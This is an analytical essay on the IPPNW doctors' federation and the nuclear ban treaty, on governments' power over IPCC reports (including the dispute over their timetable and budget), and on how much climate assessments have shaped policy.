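Lown's defence of the letter is poor. He told Spencer that Sakharov had called for American missiles aimed at his own country, and that any Harvard professor who did the equivalent would face an outcry. But Sakharov made his well-known argument for new American missiles in 1983, ten years after Chazov signed the letter, and a Harvard professor would not have been sent into internal exile, as Sakharov was. Lown also defended Marat Vartanian, a Soviet psychiatrist in IPPNW whom critics linked to the confinement of dissidents in mental hospitals. Lown conceded that Vartanian had been an apologist for the system, and IPPNW left him off the speakers' list at its 1986 congress.

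His better argument is that without such access IPPNW would have had nothing to offer. "Had I reached out to anybody else, we would have had much less impact," he said of Chazov. Soviet listeners paid attention to Chazov because they assumed he spoke with permission. The Norwegian Nobel Committee, in its *Press release* (1985), also attached particular importance to IPPNW's joint Soviet-American founding.

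The Los Angeles statement suggests that Chazov used his position to push against official policy at least once, and at some risk. Lown says Chazov also ignored changes that the ideology chief's staff demanded to a speech he gave to the party's Central Committee in about 1982. The federation could also shelter people whom communist governments disliked. Lown recalled that 12 of about 30 founders of New Forum, an opposition group that helped to bring down the East German government in 1989, were IPPNW activists. All this evidence comes from Lown, a loyal friend of Chazov's. It is still enough to reject the charge that IPPNW was simply a Soviet front, though not enough to call its Soviet branch independent.

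### From the World Court to a ban

After the Cold War, IPPNW launched the World Court Project with the International Peace Bureau and an association of lawyers. The project lobbied governments to ask the International Court of Justice whether nuclear weapons were legal. In 1993 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) asked the Court whether using nuclear weapons in war would be legal, given the effects on health and the environment. In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked a broader question about both the threat and the use of nuclear weapons.

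The doctors' own route, through the WHO, failed on 8 July 1996, when the Court declined by eleven votes to three to answer the organisation's question. The judges reasoned that the WHO may deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, but that those effects are the same whether or not using the weapons is legal, so legality was not its business. IPPNW had faced the same gap between medical knowledge and policy from the start.

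The judges did answer the General Assembly. They held that threatening or using nuclear weapons would generally break the laws of war, but could not decide about an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. They split seven to seven on this, and the president's casting vote settled it. Since national survival is the reason nuclear-armed states usually give for keeping the weapons, none of them had to change anything. But the judges all agreed that states have a duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament and to complete those negotiations.

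IPPNW then decided to stop waiting for the nuclear-armed states to act. In 2007 it launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) at a diplomatic meeting in Vienna, and ICAN grew to hundreds of partner organisations in more than 100 countries. Between 2013 and 2014, three conferences in Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna presented the medical consequences of nuclear war to governments. ICAN then called for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, even if the countries that had them did not join. The UN General Assembly agreed to negotiations that no single state could block, and 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons on 7 July 2017. ICAN won that year's Nobel Peace Prize, and the treaty took effect on 22 January 2021.

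IPPNW's best case for having changed what governments did is that it founded the campaign for a specific treaty, which now exists. Friendly governments such as Austria and Mexico did much of the diplomatic work and might have attempted something similar without the doctors, but they cited the medical evidence as the basis for their initiative.

The campaign's effect on the nuclear danger itself is much harder to find. The treaty bans developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. By late November 2026 it had 75 parties and 26 further signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). That is only two more countries in total than the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025) counted fourteen months earlier. All nine nuclear-armed states, NATO's members, Japan, South Korea and Australia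 have stayed out, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). Nearly all the countries that joined had already promised under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. The number of warheads available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year running, to more than 9,700, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

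Supporters expect the treaty to work slowly, by making the weapons shameful to own. At its first review conference, which ended in New York on 4 December 2026, the parties condemned "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. Opponents argue that the treaty is divisive and could weaken the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. The older treaty's last three review conferences ended without agreement, but the first of those failures came in 2015, two years before the ban existed.

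### The UN panel on the effects of nuclear war

Governments have now given scientists a mandate to return to the doctors' original subject. In December 2024 the General Assembly created an independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War, to study how such a war would affect climate, health, farming and economies from the first days to decades afterwards. The UN had not published a comparable study since 1988. In the committee vote, 144 states voted in favour and 30 abstained. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against, the United States abstained, and China voted in favour, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024).

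The Secretary-General chose the panel's 21 members from government nominations and a public call for candidates, and they serve in a personal capacity, according to the panel's chair in remarks published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). They began work in September 2025, split into seven working groups and planned to meet every three months. Their report is due by autumn 2027. In May 2025 the WHO's member states also voted, by 84 to 14 with 28 abstentions, to update the organisation's own assessment of the health effects of nuclear war, which is more than thirty years old. IPPNW's Geneva office had lobbied for that vote.

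The UN panel should have more authority with governments than a campaigning federation can, provided that its members keep to the effects of nuclear war, which may be difficult. One deputy chair, Masao Tomonaga, is a doctor who survived the Nagasaki bomb. At the outset he told reporters that a world without nuclear weapons was impossible "without breaking away from nuclear deterrence policies", according to The Japan Times. The three governments that voted against the panel could quote him to dismiss its findings.

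## How independent is the IPCC of the governments that approve its reports?

The scientists who write the IPCC's reports have a good deal of independence, but they work for a panel of governments. No government can force them to publish a finding they think is wrong. But governments can decide what a report covers, keep a sentence out of the summary that most officials read, and hold up the panel's timetable and budget. Since 2024 they have failed to agree on the timetable at six meetings in a row.

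### Who decides what

Each cycle lasts five to seven years and begins when the 195 member governments elect a Bureau of climate experts from all regions to lead the work until the cycle ends. The current Bureau took office in July 2023 under Jim Skea, a British energy researcher.

Governments then agree on an outline for each report. A government that wants to keep a subject out has its best chance at this point, because the report has no authors yet to argue for including it. In February 2025, for example, governments could not agree on what to cover in a guide to counting the carbon dioxide that countries capture or remove from the air. They agreed only in October, when the IPCC (2025) announced that work on the guide could move to its next stage.

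Governments nominate authors and the Bureau selects from the nominees, mainly for their expertise but also for a balance of regions, gender and experience. *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026) reports that the Bureau chose 721 of 2,858 nominees for the sixth assessment, which ended in 2023. A government can withhold a nomination but can't be sure that a particular nominee will be chosen. Countries with many scientists are still well represented. The United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and India supplied more than a third of authors for the volume on cutting emissions. The IPCC did not pay the volume's authors, about four in five of whom worked at universities or research institutes, 5 per cent in national ministries and 6 per cent in companies, including Saudi Aramco and Chevron.

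IPCC authors review thousands of published papers and do no new research. Outside experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments on the second, and governments alone on the last. In all three rounds, the authors decide whether to change the text.

Governments gain a veto only at the end, when their delegates go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line with the lead authors. The panel decides by consensus, so one delegation can hold up a sentence. Delegates can soften, shorten or delete statements, but they can't add a claim that the chapters don't support, because the lead authors can refuse it. Governments accept each volume as a whole, without editing the chapters, which often run to more than 1,000 pages. Each statement in the summary ends with a list of the chapter sections it is based on, so readers can find out what the delegates cut.

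Quartz described one such session in March 2023, which ran two days over schedule as governments approved the synthesis report of the sixth assessment. Saudi Arabia resisted a Finnish proposal to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, and Norway weakened wording on emission cuts. China tried to remove the finding that carbon pollution must fall by two-thirds within 12 years to keep warming to 1.5 degrees, but was willing to leave the figures in a chart.

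Outsiders know such details mainly because the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that covers UN environmental talks, sits in on the closed sessions. The panel's own minutes don't name speakers. The Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) describes an argument about this in Bangkok in March 2026. Germany and France wanted the minutes to show who had said what. Saudi Arabia objected even to recording how many countries had taken each side, and India argued that numbers don't matter in a body that works by consensus. The panel put off approving the minutes of three sessions. Anonymous minutes help a government that wants to weaken a finding without defending the change at home.

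### What "likely" means

IPCC authors use fixed terms for uncertainty. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, and "very likely" at least 90 per cent. In 2021, for example, they wrote that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would likely warm the world by 2.5 to 4 degrees, which leaves up to one chance in three that the true figure is outside that range. When they can't give a probability, they state their confidence on a scale from very low to very high, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees.

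The IPCC's likelihood scale gives authors some protection in the approval session. A delegate who wants to change "very likely" to "likely" has to argue that the probability is lower, and the authors can ask for the evidence. Without the scale, the delegate could simply ask for milder wording. The terms are less effective with the public. When the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested them on ordinary readers, many took "very likely" to mean a probability well below the scale's minimum of 90 per cent.

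### Measuring governments' influence on the text

Crippa and Bayer, who presented their paper at the Political Economy of International Organization conference, have the best data on how much governments change the IPCC's text. They collected all 4,954 government comments on the draft summary of the 2022 volume on cutting emissions. They excluded comments that corrected grammar, made several points or concerned several passages, and those from the European Union, leaving 3,646. Research assistants compared the drafts before and after the comments and recorded whether the IPCC authors had changed the text to accommodate each comment and whether they had deleted anything.

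The summary lists the chapters behind each passage, so Crippa and Bayer could also identify the authors who had handled each comment and calculate what share of them worked in the commenting country.

IPCC authors changed the text in response to 31 per cent of the comments and deleted something after 8 per cent, making more than 1,000 changes to a 40-page draft. American and German comments succeeded 37 per cent of the time and Australian ones 43 per cent. To separate national ties from other advantages, Crippa and Bayer compared comments on the same passage and allowed for each country's general rate of success. The chance of acceptance rose by about 0.7 points for each percentage point of the writing team that worked at universities in the commenting country. A British comment gained roughly 7 points if a tenth of the team worked at British universities, and more than 20 if a third did.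 The chance of a deletion rose from 4 per cent at the lowest share to 8 per cent at the highest, though the statistical evidence for that is weaker.

Authors who worked for ministries, companies or international bodies showed no clear favouritism. Crippa and Bayer therefore doubt that governments put pressure on authors, and suspect that academics are thinking of their careers. Governments make appointments and fund research, and two-thirds of the 225 past authors Crippa and Bayer surveyed agreed that IPCC reports influence national research priorities. About half had felt, or heard colleagues describe, a conflict between protecting the report's integrity and promoting their own work. Only 10 per cent considered the summaries purely scientific.

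One reason for caution about these results is that an accepted comment may simply improve the text. For example, one American comment asked why solar and wind, with about the same installed capacity, had different shares of electricity generation, and the IPCC authors added an explanation.

Britain might also send better comments on subjects where it has many scientists. The method removes a country's overall advantage but not its advantage on one topic. Crippa and Bayer checked the comments' length, readability and vocabulary, and the result held. However, none of these measures whether a comment was right.

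Crippa and Bayer's own experiment also failed to confirm the result. They showed 167 past IPCC authors six invented passages with invented government comments, and attributed each comment to a randomly chosen government. Participants were no more likely to accept a comment from their own government, and if anything slightly less likely. Crippa and Bayer point out that they would have needed about 400 participants to detect an effect of that size. They also argue that real authors decide as a team, so nobody can blame an individual, and can justify a change by pointing to the full report. This may be true, but they came up with the explanation after seeing the result. The correlation they found is solid, but its cause is still uncertain.

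### What happens in the room

Governments submit written comments before the approval session, and their delegates can make more drastic cuts once it starts. In Berlin in April 2014, governments approving the summary on cutting emissions removed figures that grouped countries by income, because some delegations feared that treaty negotiators would use the groupings against them. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that governments had cut about three-quarters of the summary's text on his subject. He wrote that delegates had worked to suppress anything that might weaken their position in the climate talks. Stavins had an interest in keeping his own text, but several other authors protested in Science about the deleted figures. All the deleted material remained in the chapters.

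Scientists, as well as governments, can make a report cautious. In 2013 the historians Keynyn Brysse and Naomi Oreskes and their colleagues argued that climate scientists tend towards "erring on the side of least drama", because they value restraint and fear the embarrassment of a false alarm more than that of an underestimate. For example, the IPCC's 2007 assessment projected a sea level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but left out any further speeding up of the ice sheets' flow into the sea because the models of the time couldn't represent it. The 2013 assessment included an estimate for it and projected 26 to 82 centimetres for roughly the same period. The 2007 report had included a caveat about the omission, but many readers saw only the numbers.

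This kind of caution would remain even if governments no longer approved the reports. It also makes it harder to blame a weak sentence on delegates, since the authors may have written it that way themselves.

### Does approval bind the governments that give it?

Defenders of line-by-line approval reply that it commits governments to the findings. A minister has more trouble dismissing a text that her own delegation approved than a paper by professors. Crippa and Bayer accept that international organisations involve governments in writing reports mainly to make the reports more legitimate and more binding. As an example, Bill Hare, who heads the research group Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that IPCC authors attended the workshops of the first global stocktake, which ended in 2023, and used the reports to answer countries that claimed to be doing enough.

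But approval commits a government only to the text it accepted. An oil exporter that keeps a phrase out of the summary gets a milder text and can later cite the omission in arguments like the United Arab Emirates' "no science" claim at COP28.

Letting governments approve the summary seems a reasonable bargain when a finding is strong and delegates can only weaken its wording. It is worse when the subject is politically awkward and the evidence is mixed, as with the figures that governments cut in Berlin, because delegates then have more room to remove the subject altogether. It also matters that governments don't edit the chapters of the full volume, because readers can then check the summary against an independent text.

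### The Himalayan glacier error

The best-known mistake in an IPCC report came from a poorly sourced claim, not from governments. The 2007 volume on the impacts of climate change gave a very high likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if the world kept warming at its current rate. Glaciers of that size could not melt so quickly. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a magazine interview with a glaciologist.

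The sentence was in a chapter, not the summary, so delegates never approved it line by line. During government review, Japan's reviewers asked how certain the claim was, but the authors left it in. In November 2009 a paper for India's environment ministry argued that the glaciers were not retreating abnormally. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, called the argument "voodoo science". Two months later the IPCC admitted the mistake and expressed regret.

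In March 2010 Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. That August a committee chaired by the economist Harold Shapiro reported that the process was a success overall, but that the management was outdated and reviewers' comments were handled too loosely. Over the next two years governments set up an executive committee to act between sessions, adopted a policy on conflicts of interest and a procedure for correcting errors, tightened the rules on sources outside scientific journals, and limited the chair to one term. They did not adopt Shapiro's proposal to put people from outside the panel on the executive committee.

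The committee also noticed that approval sessions often end in all-night meetings, which favour people with stamina and governments with large delegations. Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China* shows that the problem remains. A session in Hangzhou in February 2025 ran over by more than 30 hours, and many delegates from small island states and the poorest countries had to leave before the others took the final decisions.

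The panel's rules require it to review its procedures at least every five years. When the review came up in Bangkok in March 2026, governments first seemed to agree that the procedures worked well and needed only small adjustments. Some then called for a comprehensive review with no deadline, and the panel postponed the matter. Any reform that limited governments' power would need the consent of all those governments.

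### The dispute over dates

In each of the first six cycles, governments took between seven months and a year and eleven months to agree on publication dates. The seventh cycle began in July 2023, and after almost three and a half years the three main volumes still have no dates. Governments have agreed only that the synthesis report will come out in 2029. They failed to settle the rest in Istanbul, Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima and Bangkok, and failed for the sixth time running in Addis Ababa in October 2026. Skea suspended that session and called it a "profound disappointment", according to Carbon Brief's *Why a pivotal IPCC meeting in Ethiopia ended in 'profound disappointment'* (2026).

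The dispute stems from an old mismatch between the stocktake, which takes place every five years, and the IPCC's recent cycles, which have lasted about seven. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) reports that governments saw the problem in 2017 and considered shorter cycles, ten-year cycles with updates in between, and special reports timed for the stocktake. The group they set up to choose between these options ended in deadlock.

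The next stocktake ends at a climate summit in November 2028. In Addis Ababa delegates narrowed seven proposals down to four:

| Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions | Volumes that would miss the stocktake |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | None |
| May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | None |
| May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | Cutting emissions |
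| May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | Impacts and cutting emissions |

The last row follows suggestions from Saudi Arabia and India, and Russia called it "ideal". *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) also lists China and Kenya among the countries that resisted a deadline tied to the summit. Many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries wanted all three volumes by 2028.

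Among the countries that want more time, Kenya and India stress fairness. Patricia Nying'uro, who handles IPCC matters for Kenya, argued that researchers in poorer countries need longer to do and publish studies before the authors' cut-off date. Small ministries would also have to review several drafts at once. Saudi Arabia and Russia add that the IPCC has a broader purpose than serving the stocktake.

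The fairness argument has some force, because journals publish relatively little research from poor countries and a report that leaves it out will be worse. But the least developed countries and the small island states, which have the smallest ministries, mostly want the earlier dates. The scientists who lead the volumes also replied that they overlapped the reviews on purpose, so that experts could read the drafts side by side. Saint Kitts and Nevis argued that the schedule is shorter than the last one only because it includes fewer special reports.

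Some governments probably also worry that the findings will increase the pressure on them to cut emissions. Three anonymous delegates told the news site Climate Home that this was why China and some richer developing countries wanted to keep the reports out of the stocktake. The delegates may have been on the other side of the dispute, but their account is plausible because, as an observer from Greenpeace East Asia told Carbon Brief, these governments have also slowed down the climate negotiations.

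Governments can control a report more subtly by delaying it than by editing it, because no finding changes and no delegate has to argue with a scientist. A volume published in 2029 can't inform a decision made in 2028. Governments would still have other sources, such as the UN Environment Programme's yearly emissions reports, but they could reject those more easily because they have not approved them line by line.

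The consensus rule favours governments that want to wait, because the early dates need everyone's agreement and opponents can block them by continuing to refuse. Antigua and Barbuda had proposed finishing all three volumes by April 2028, which is no longer possible. India was right to point out in Addis Ababa that finishing them before June 2028, when the stocktake's technical phase ends, no longer looked feasible, but three years of disagreement were part of the reason.

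Skea had warned that the reports could be ready for the stocktake only if governments agreed on dates by the end of 2026. In early December, at a resumed online session, they postponed the question to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. If Skea's deadline was real, the countries that wanted later reports have got their way without persuading the others. IPCC authors kept working while governments argued, and by late 2025 they were following a schedule that would allow approval of all three volumes by July 2028, so the earlier dates may still be possible.

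### Money

The IPCC pays for its secretariat, its meetings and the travel of scientists and officials from poorer countries from a trust fund of voluntary government contributions. In March 2026 Inger Andersen, the head of the UN Environment Programme, warned that spending had exceeded contributions for several years. If the fund runs out of money, the countries that depend on it for travel will be the first to drop out, which would make the panel less representative just as governments are arguing about fairness.

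Governments also argued over the dates through the budget. In earlier years they had agreed on the authors' work one year at a time, which was possible because the rival timetables were the same at first. Skea told Carbon Brief that the timetables diverge from 2027, when they place the authors' meetings and the review periods at different times. The 2027 budget therefore favours the early dates if it pays for a review that year and the late dates if it doesn't. Some governments objected to budget proposals for this reason.

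The Addis Ababa session ended without a budget for 2027, leaving the panel at risk of having to stop much of its work in January. Carbon Brief's *How the IPCC narrowly avoided a financial 'precipice'* (2026) quotes a post by the Chilean delegate Fabrice Lambert, also a contributing author, who explained that without an approved budget the secretariat may not spend even the money it already has. *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) reports that the people writing the coming reports published an open letter in November about the funding crunch and the missing timetable.

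Early on 4 December, governments agreed on a budget of $11.7 million, according to La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos*. In a press release that day, the IPCC said work could continue on all the planned reports and quoted Skea praising the panel's "resilience". Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the group on physical science, called the release "misleading" because the work would continue only "under very difficult conditions", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Skea later called the deal a "severe compromise". The budget covers only part of what the panel needs for 2027, and the money is secure only for the short term.

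Holding the session online also excluded most of Africa. More than 30 African countries had written to the secretariat beforehand about unreliable electricity and internet connections, and a negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten African countries managed to take part. Several governments had justified the delay that led to this meeting by the need to include poorer countries.

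The panel also lost one of its main supporters during the dispute. American officials had already stayed away from the Hangzhou session in February 2025, Dawn reported. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would withdraw from the IPCC and more than 60 other organisations. By March the withdrawal had put the budget under significant pressure, according to Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026). The fund was already shrinking before the withdrawal.

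The withdrawal reduces both the panel's income and American influence on the text. The United States submitted more comments on the 2022 summary than any other government, 540 by Crippa and Bayer's count, and they succeeded more often than average. If it stays away from the next approval sessions, it can't weaken the summaries, but it can disown them more easily than a government that approved every line. The IPCC replied to the announcement that participation is voluntary and open to every member of the United Nations, so an American delegation could return to any session and veto a sentence.

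## How much have climate and ozone assessments changed policy?

Climate assessments contributed to most of the major climate agreements since 1990, but they had little effect on how much each country promised to cut emissions. Ozone assessments changed policy more. In 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Within three years, after scientists showed that halving would not be enough, governments agreed to stop using them altogether. The ozone problem was much easier to solve, which probably explains more of the difference than the quality of the advice does.

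### IPCC reports and the decisions that followed

Influence between the IPCC and climate policy runs both ways, according to Rolf Lidskog and Göran Sundqvist's *Influence*, a chapter in a Cambridge volume on the IPCC edited by De Pryck and Hulme (2022). Governments commission the panel's reports, and negotiations affect what scientists study. Each major report came out not long before a major climate decision, but the chapter calls it far too simple to credit the report with the decision. Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC*, a guide by an American campaign group, makes this kind of link when it credits the panel's work with influencing both the 1995 Berlin talks and the Kyoto Protocol.

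| IPCC report | Decision that followed | What the evidence supports | Main rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Climate convention, 1992 | A contribution, probably a large one | UN officials already wanted a convention; public alarm in 1988 |
| 1995 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | A cause of the accounting rules, a modest contribution to the rest | Governments had already agreed to negotiate binding cuts; bargaining set the numbers |
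| 2013–14 | Paris Agreement, 2015 | A contribution | A US-China deal; voluntary pledges; cheaper clean energy |
| 2018, on 1.5°C | Net zero laws from 2019 | A cause of some laws' content, only a sequence for others | Protests; plans that predated the report |

### The 1992 convention

The strongest testimony for the IPCC's influence comes from Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the negotiations for the 1992 climate convention. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) quotes him as saying that the convention would "definitely not" have been possible without the panel. Ripert said that one of the IPCC's working groups had drafted possible elements of a convention, so the negotiators did not have to start from nothing. He also cited the briefings that Bert Bolin, the panel's chair, gave at every negotiating session, and the scientists' confirmation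 of their main findings just before the summit in Rio de Janeiro.

Ripert had chaired the IPCC's committee on developing countries, so he was not the disinterested outsider Agrawala takes him for. Agrawala had worked for the panel himself. But the fate of an earlier group supports Ripert's view. In 1986 two UN agencies and an international council of scientists set up an advisory group of six experts on greenhouse gases. Bolin, a member, recalled that it had "no money and no muscle". Workshops held under its name in 1987 proposed limiting warming to 0.1°C per decade, which was bolder than anything the IPCC recommended. By the time the full recommendations came out in 1990, the IPCC's first report had overshadowed them. Governments paid attention to that report, which they had helped to write.

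Some kind of climate convention was likely even without the IPCC. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) had called for one in 1985, after negotiating an ozone convention. In June 1988, five months before the IPCC first met, a conference in Toronto urged governments to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent by 2005. The legal scholar Daniel Bodansky argues that growing knowledge was probably not enough to put climate change on the political agenda, according to an annotated bibliography by Allan. The IPCC probably brought more governments in, and sooner. It could not make the convention strong, because the United States opposed binding targets, and the convention has none.

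Agrawala concluded in 1997 that the panel's reports had an "occasional, but significant" influence on policymaking, mostly by triggering and sustaining concern. Lidskog and Sundqvist report that a year later he went further, arguing that neither the convention nor Kyoto would have been possible without the IPCC. He also pointed out that fossil fuel lobbies spent heavily on attacking the reports. That is fairly good evidence of influence, because lobbyists with money at stake must have thought the reports mattered, though they may have been wrong.

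### Kyoto

The IPCC's second assessment cannot have prompted the decision to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol. Governments agreed in Berlin in April 1995 to negotiate binding cuts for industrial countries, and the IPCC did not complete the assessment until that December. The assessment still helped supporters of a strong treaty. IPCC scientists had concluded that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on the climate, and Tim Wirth, the chief American negotiator, argued that it was time to "put the science behind us" and commit to binding targets.

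Delegates at Kyoto hardly discussed the science, Bolin recalled in his 2007 history of the panel, though they had used the IPCC's reports to prepare. *Leadership and Climate Talks* (2013) likewise describes traditional bargaining between states as prominent in the negotiations. The United States agreed to cut emissions by 7 per cent from 1990 levels by 2008–2012, according to *From Science to Policy*, an MIT paper. The European Union accepted 8 per cent and Japan 6 per cent. No IPCC report had recommended any of these figures. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound rich countries and exempted poor ones, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

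The IPCC's clearest effect was on how the Kyoto Protocol counted emissions. The protocol covers six greenhouse gases, so governments needed a common measure for them. The IPCC had published one in 1990, called global warming potential, which compares the warming from a tonne of each gas with that from a tonne of carbon dioxide. Methane's value depends on the period chosen, because the gas is powerful but short-lived. In the 1995 assessment, a tonne of methane was equivalent to 56 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years and 21 tonnes over a century.

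IPCC scientists had offered several time periods for comparing the warming effects of greenhouse gases, as options for discussion. The Kyoto Protocol's negotiators chose 100 years and treated the resulting figures as fixed, and the protocol names the IPCC as their source. A country that cut methane got less than half the credit it would have received under the 20-year figure. No IPCC report has come closer to directly causing a treaty provision, though few people outside the negotiations noticed.

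The panel was worse at answering questions on time. In 1994 Raúl Estrada, Ripert's successor, complained that the IPCC had a "Dr. Frankenstein Syndrome", because it had helped to create the convention but would not give it information on request. The panel responded with short technical papers, written in about six months, that drew only on reports governments had already accepted and so did not need another line-by-line approval. Provost (2019) concludes from the panel's history that the timing of reports can influence negotiations, which is why the current dispute over the next reports' dates matters.

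### Paris and the 1.5°C report

Governments had settled much of the Paris Agreement's structure before the IPCC published its fifth assessment in 2013 and 2014. After failing to agree on binding cuts in Copenhagen in 2009, they moved to voluntary national pledges, and in 2010 they formally adopted the goal of keeping warming below 2°C. The European Union had favoured that limit since 1996, believing that it came from science, but no IPCC report has endorsed any temperature as the point where climate change becomes dangerous.

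The fifth assessment showed that peak warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide ever emitted, so stopping warming at any level means cutting net emissions to about zero. The Paris Agreement follows the same reasoning in calling for a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of the century. But a joint announcement by the United States and China in November 2014, falling prices for solar power and each country's freedom to choose its own target better explain why almost every country joined.

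The political decision on 1.5°C came before the IPCC's report on it. Small island states had campaigned for the lower limit for years, and governments added it to the Paris Agreement as an ambition. They then asked the IPCC to report on what meeting it would take. Few researchers had studied the question, so scientists had to produce much of the literature that the IPCC then reviewed.

IPCC scientists had run into trouble earlier when they gave negotiators specific numbers. A box in the 2007 assessment said that, for a 2°C goal, developed countries as a group would need to cut emissions to 25 to 40 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020. Negotiators in Bali used this range as a common reference. The scientists who wrote the box later published similar figures for developing countries, whose governments objected that the figures were unfair, and the box lost its authority.

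The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C gave governments a simple benchmark, net zero carbon dioxide emissions around 2050, and its influence on some national laws is easy to trace. A week after it was published, British ministers asked their official climate advisers whether to tighten the national target. The advisers recommended net zero by 2050 in May 2019, relying partly on the IPCC's scenarios, and Parliament made it law in June. However, a minister had already announced in April 2018, six months before the report, that the government would ask for this advice. Mass climate protests in London and a departing prime minister who wanted a legacy also helped. The IPCC influenced the target's date and level, but the government was already considering a change.

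A 2019 New Zealand law requires methane emissions from farming and waste to fall by 24 to 47 per cent by 2050, a range that ministers copied from the IPCC's scenarios for agricultural methane. The range is so unusual that nobody could plausibly have reached it independently. In October 2025 a later government announced that it would lower the range to 14 to 24 per cent.

Sweden, by contrast, passed its net zero law in 2017, before the report existed. In other countries the IPCC's findings mattered mainly as support for decisions already made. Another chapter of De Pryck and Hulme's volume cites research on how Russian officials called on scientists to justify climate policies the officials had chosen for economic and political reasons. India responded to the IPCC's mistaken claim about Himalayan glaciers by setting up its own network of scientists to assess climate change.

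### Pledges and results

In 2024 UNEP counted about 100 countries with net zero pledges, covering roughly 82 per cent of global emissions. The United States, which produces about 11 per cent, has since abandoned its pledge, so the share is now probably closer to 70 per cent.

Emissions have not started to fall. They reached 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, about the same as the year before, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), which describes the latest Emissions Gap Report. Growth has slowed, from 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent since. The table compares the cuts countries have pledged with the cuts UNEP says they need to make, all relative to 2025. Its figures come from UNEP's executive summary, reposted as Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

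| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries' new pledges, if they keep them | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Needed to stay below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 after passing it | 18% | 45% |

Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that the world will warm by about 2.8°C this century under current policies, and by 2.6°C if governments meet their pledges in full. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the projections were 3 to 3.5°C, according to a UNEP release that Tạp chí Môi trường reposted as *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*.

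That improvement is real, but it is hard to say how much of it is due to climate assessments. Solar and wind power have grown faster than forecast, partly because German subsidies and huge-scale Chinese manufacturing made them cheap. German politicians cared about the climate, and the IPCC may be part of the reason, while China also wanted an export industry. The evidence that policy reduced the danger is therefore stronger than the evidence that assessments changed policy.

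### The Emissions Gap Report

UNEP's annual Emissions Gap Report assesses whether emissions would be low enough to meet agreed temperature goals if countries kept their promises. This became a pressing question in 2010, when governments adopted a temperature goal and voluntary pledges without checking whether the two matched. UNEP's chief scientist, an expert in climate modelling, briefed environment ministers on the gap that February, and the first report came out later that year.

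Modelling groups estimate global emissions in a future year if countries meet their pledges, and the highest emissions consistent with each temperature limit. The gap is the difference between the two. UNEP shows the range of results from several groups, so that no government can dismiss the report as one team's opinion. It publishes the report shortly before the annual climate summit. Scientists write the text, and a steering committee made up mostly of policymakers oversees it. Governments comment on drafts but do not approve the text line by line.

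UNEP has surveyed national delegates at most summits since 2016. Depending on the year, between 50 and 85 per cent of those who replied said they had used the report in negotiations. The share who said they had used it to prepare their country's pledge rose from 26 per cent in 2016 to 72 per cent in 2021. These figures are encouraging but weak evidence, because only 12 to 82 delegates replied each year (in 2023, 75 per cent was nine people), and those who had read the report were probably more likely to answer.

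There is better evidence that UNEP's Emissions Gap Report changed how people discuss the problem. Climate modellers had the idea of an emissions gap before 2010, and UNEP made it a standard term in the negotiations. Countries cite the gap in their opening speeches, and the Paris Agreement's five-yearly stocktake addresses essentially the same question. But the report's editors acknowledge that nobody has estimated what the gap would be without the report.

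The report's focus on global totals probably limits its influence, because every government can agree that the gap is too large and blame the others. UNEP has resisted pressure from its governing body to include more data on individual countries, and it does not calculate each country's fair share, which has helped keep the report acceptable to all of them.

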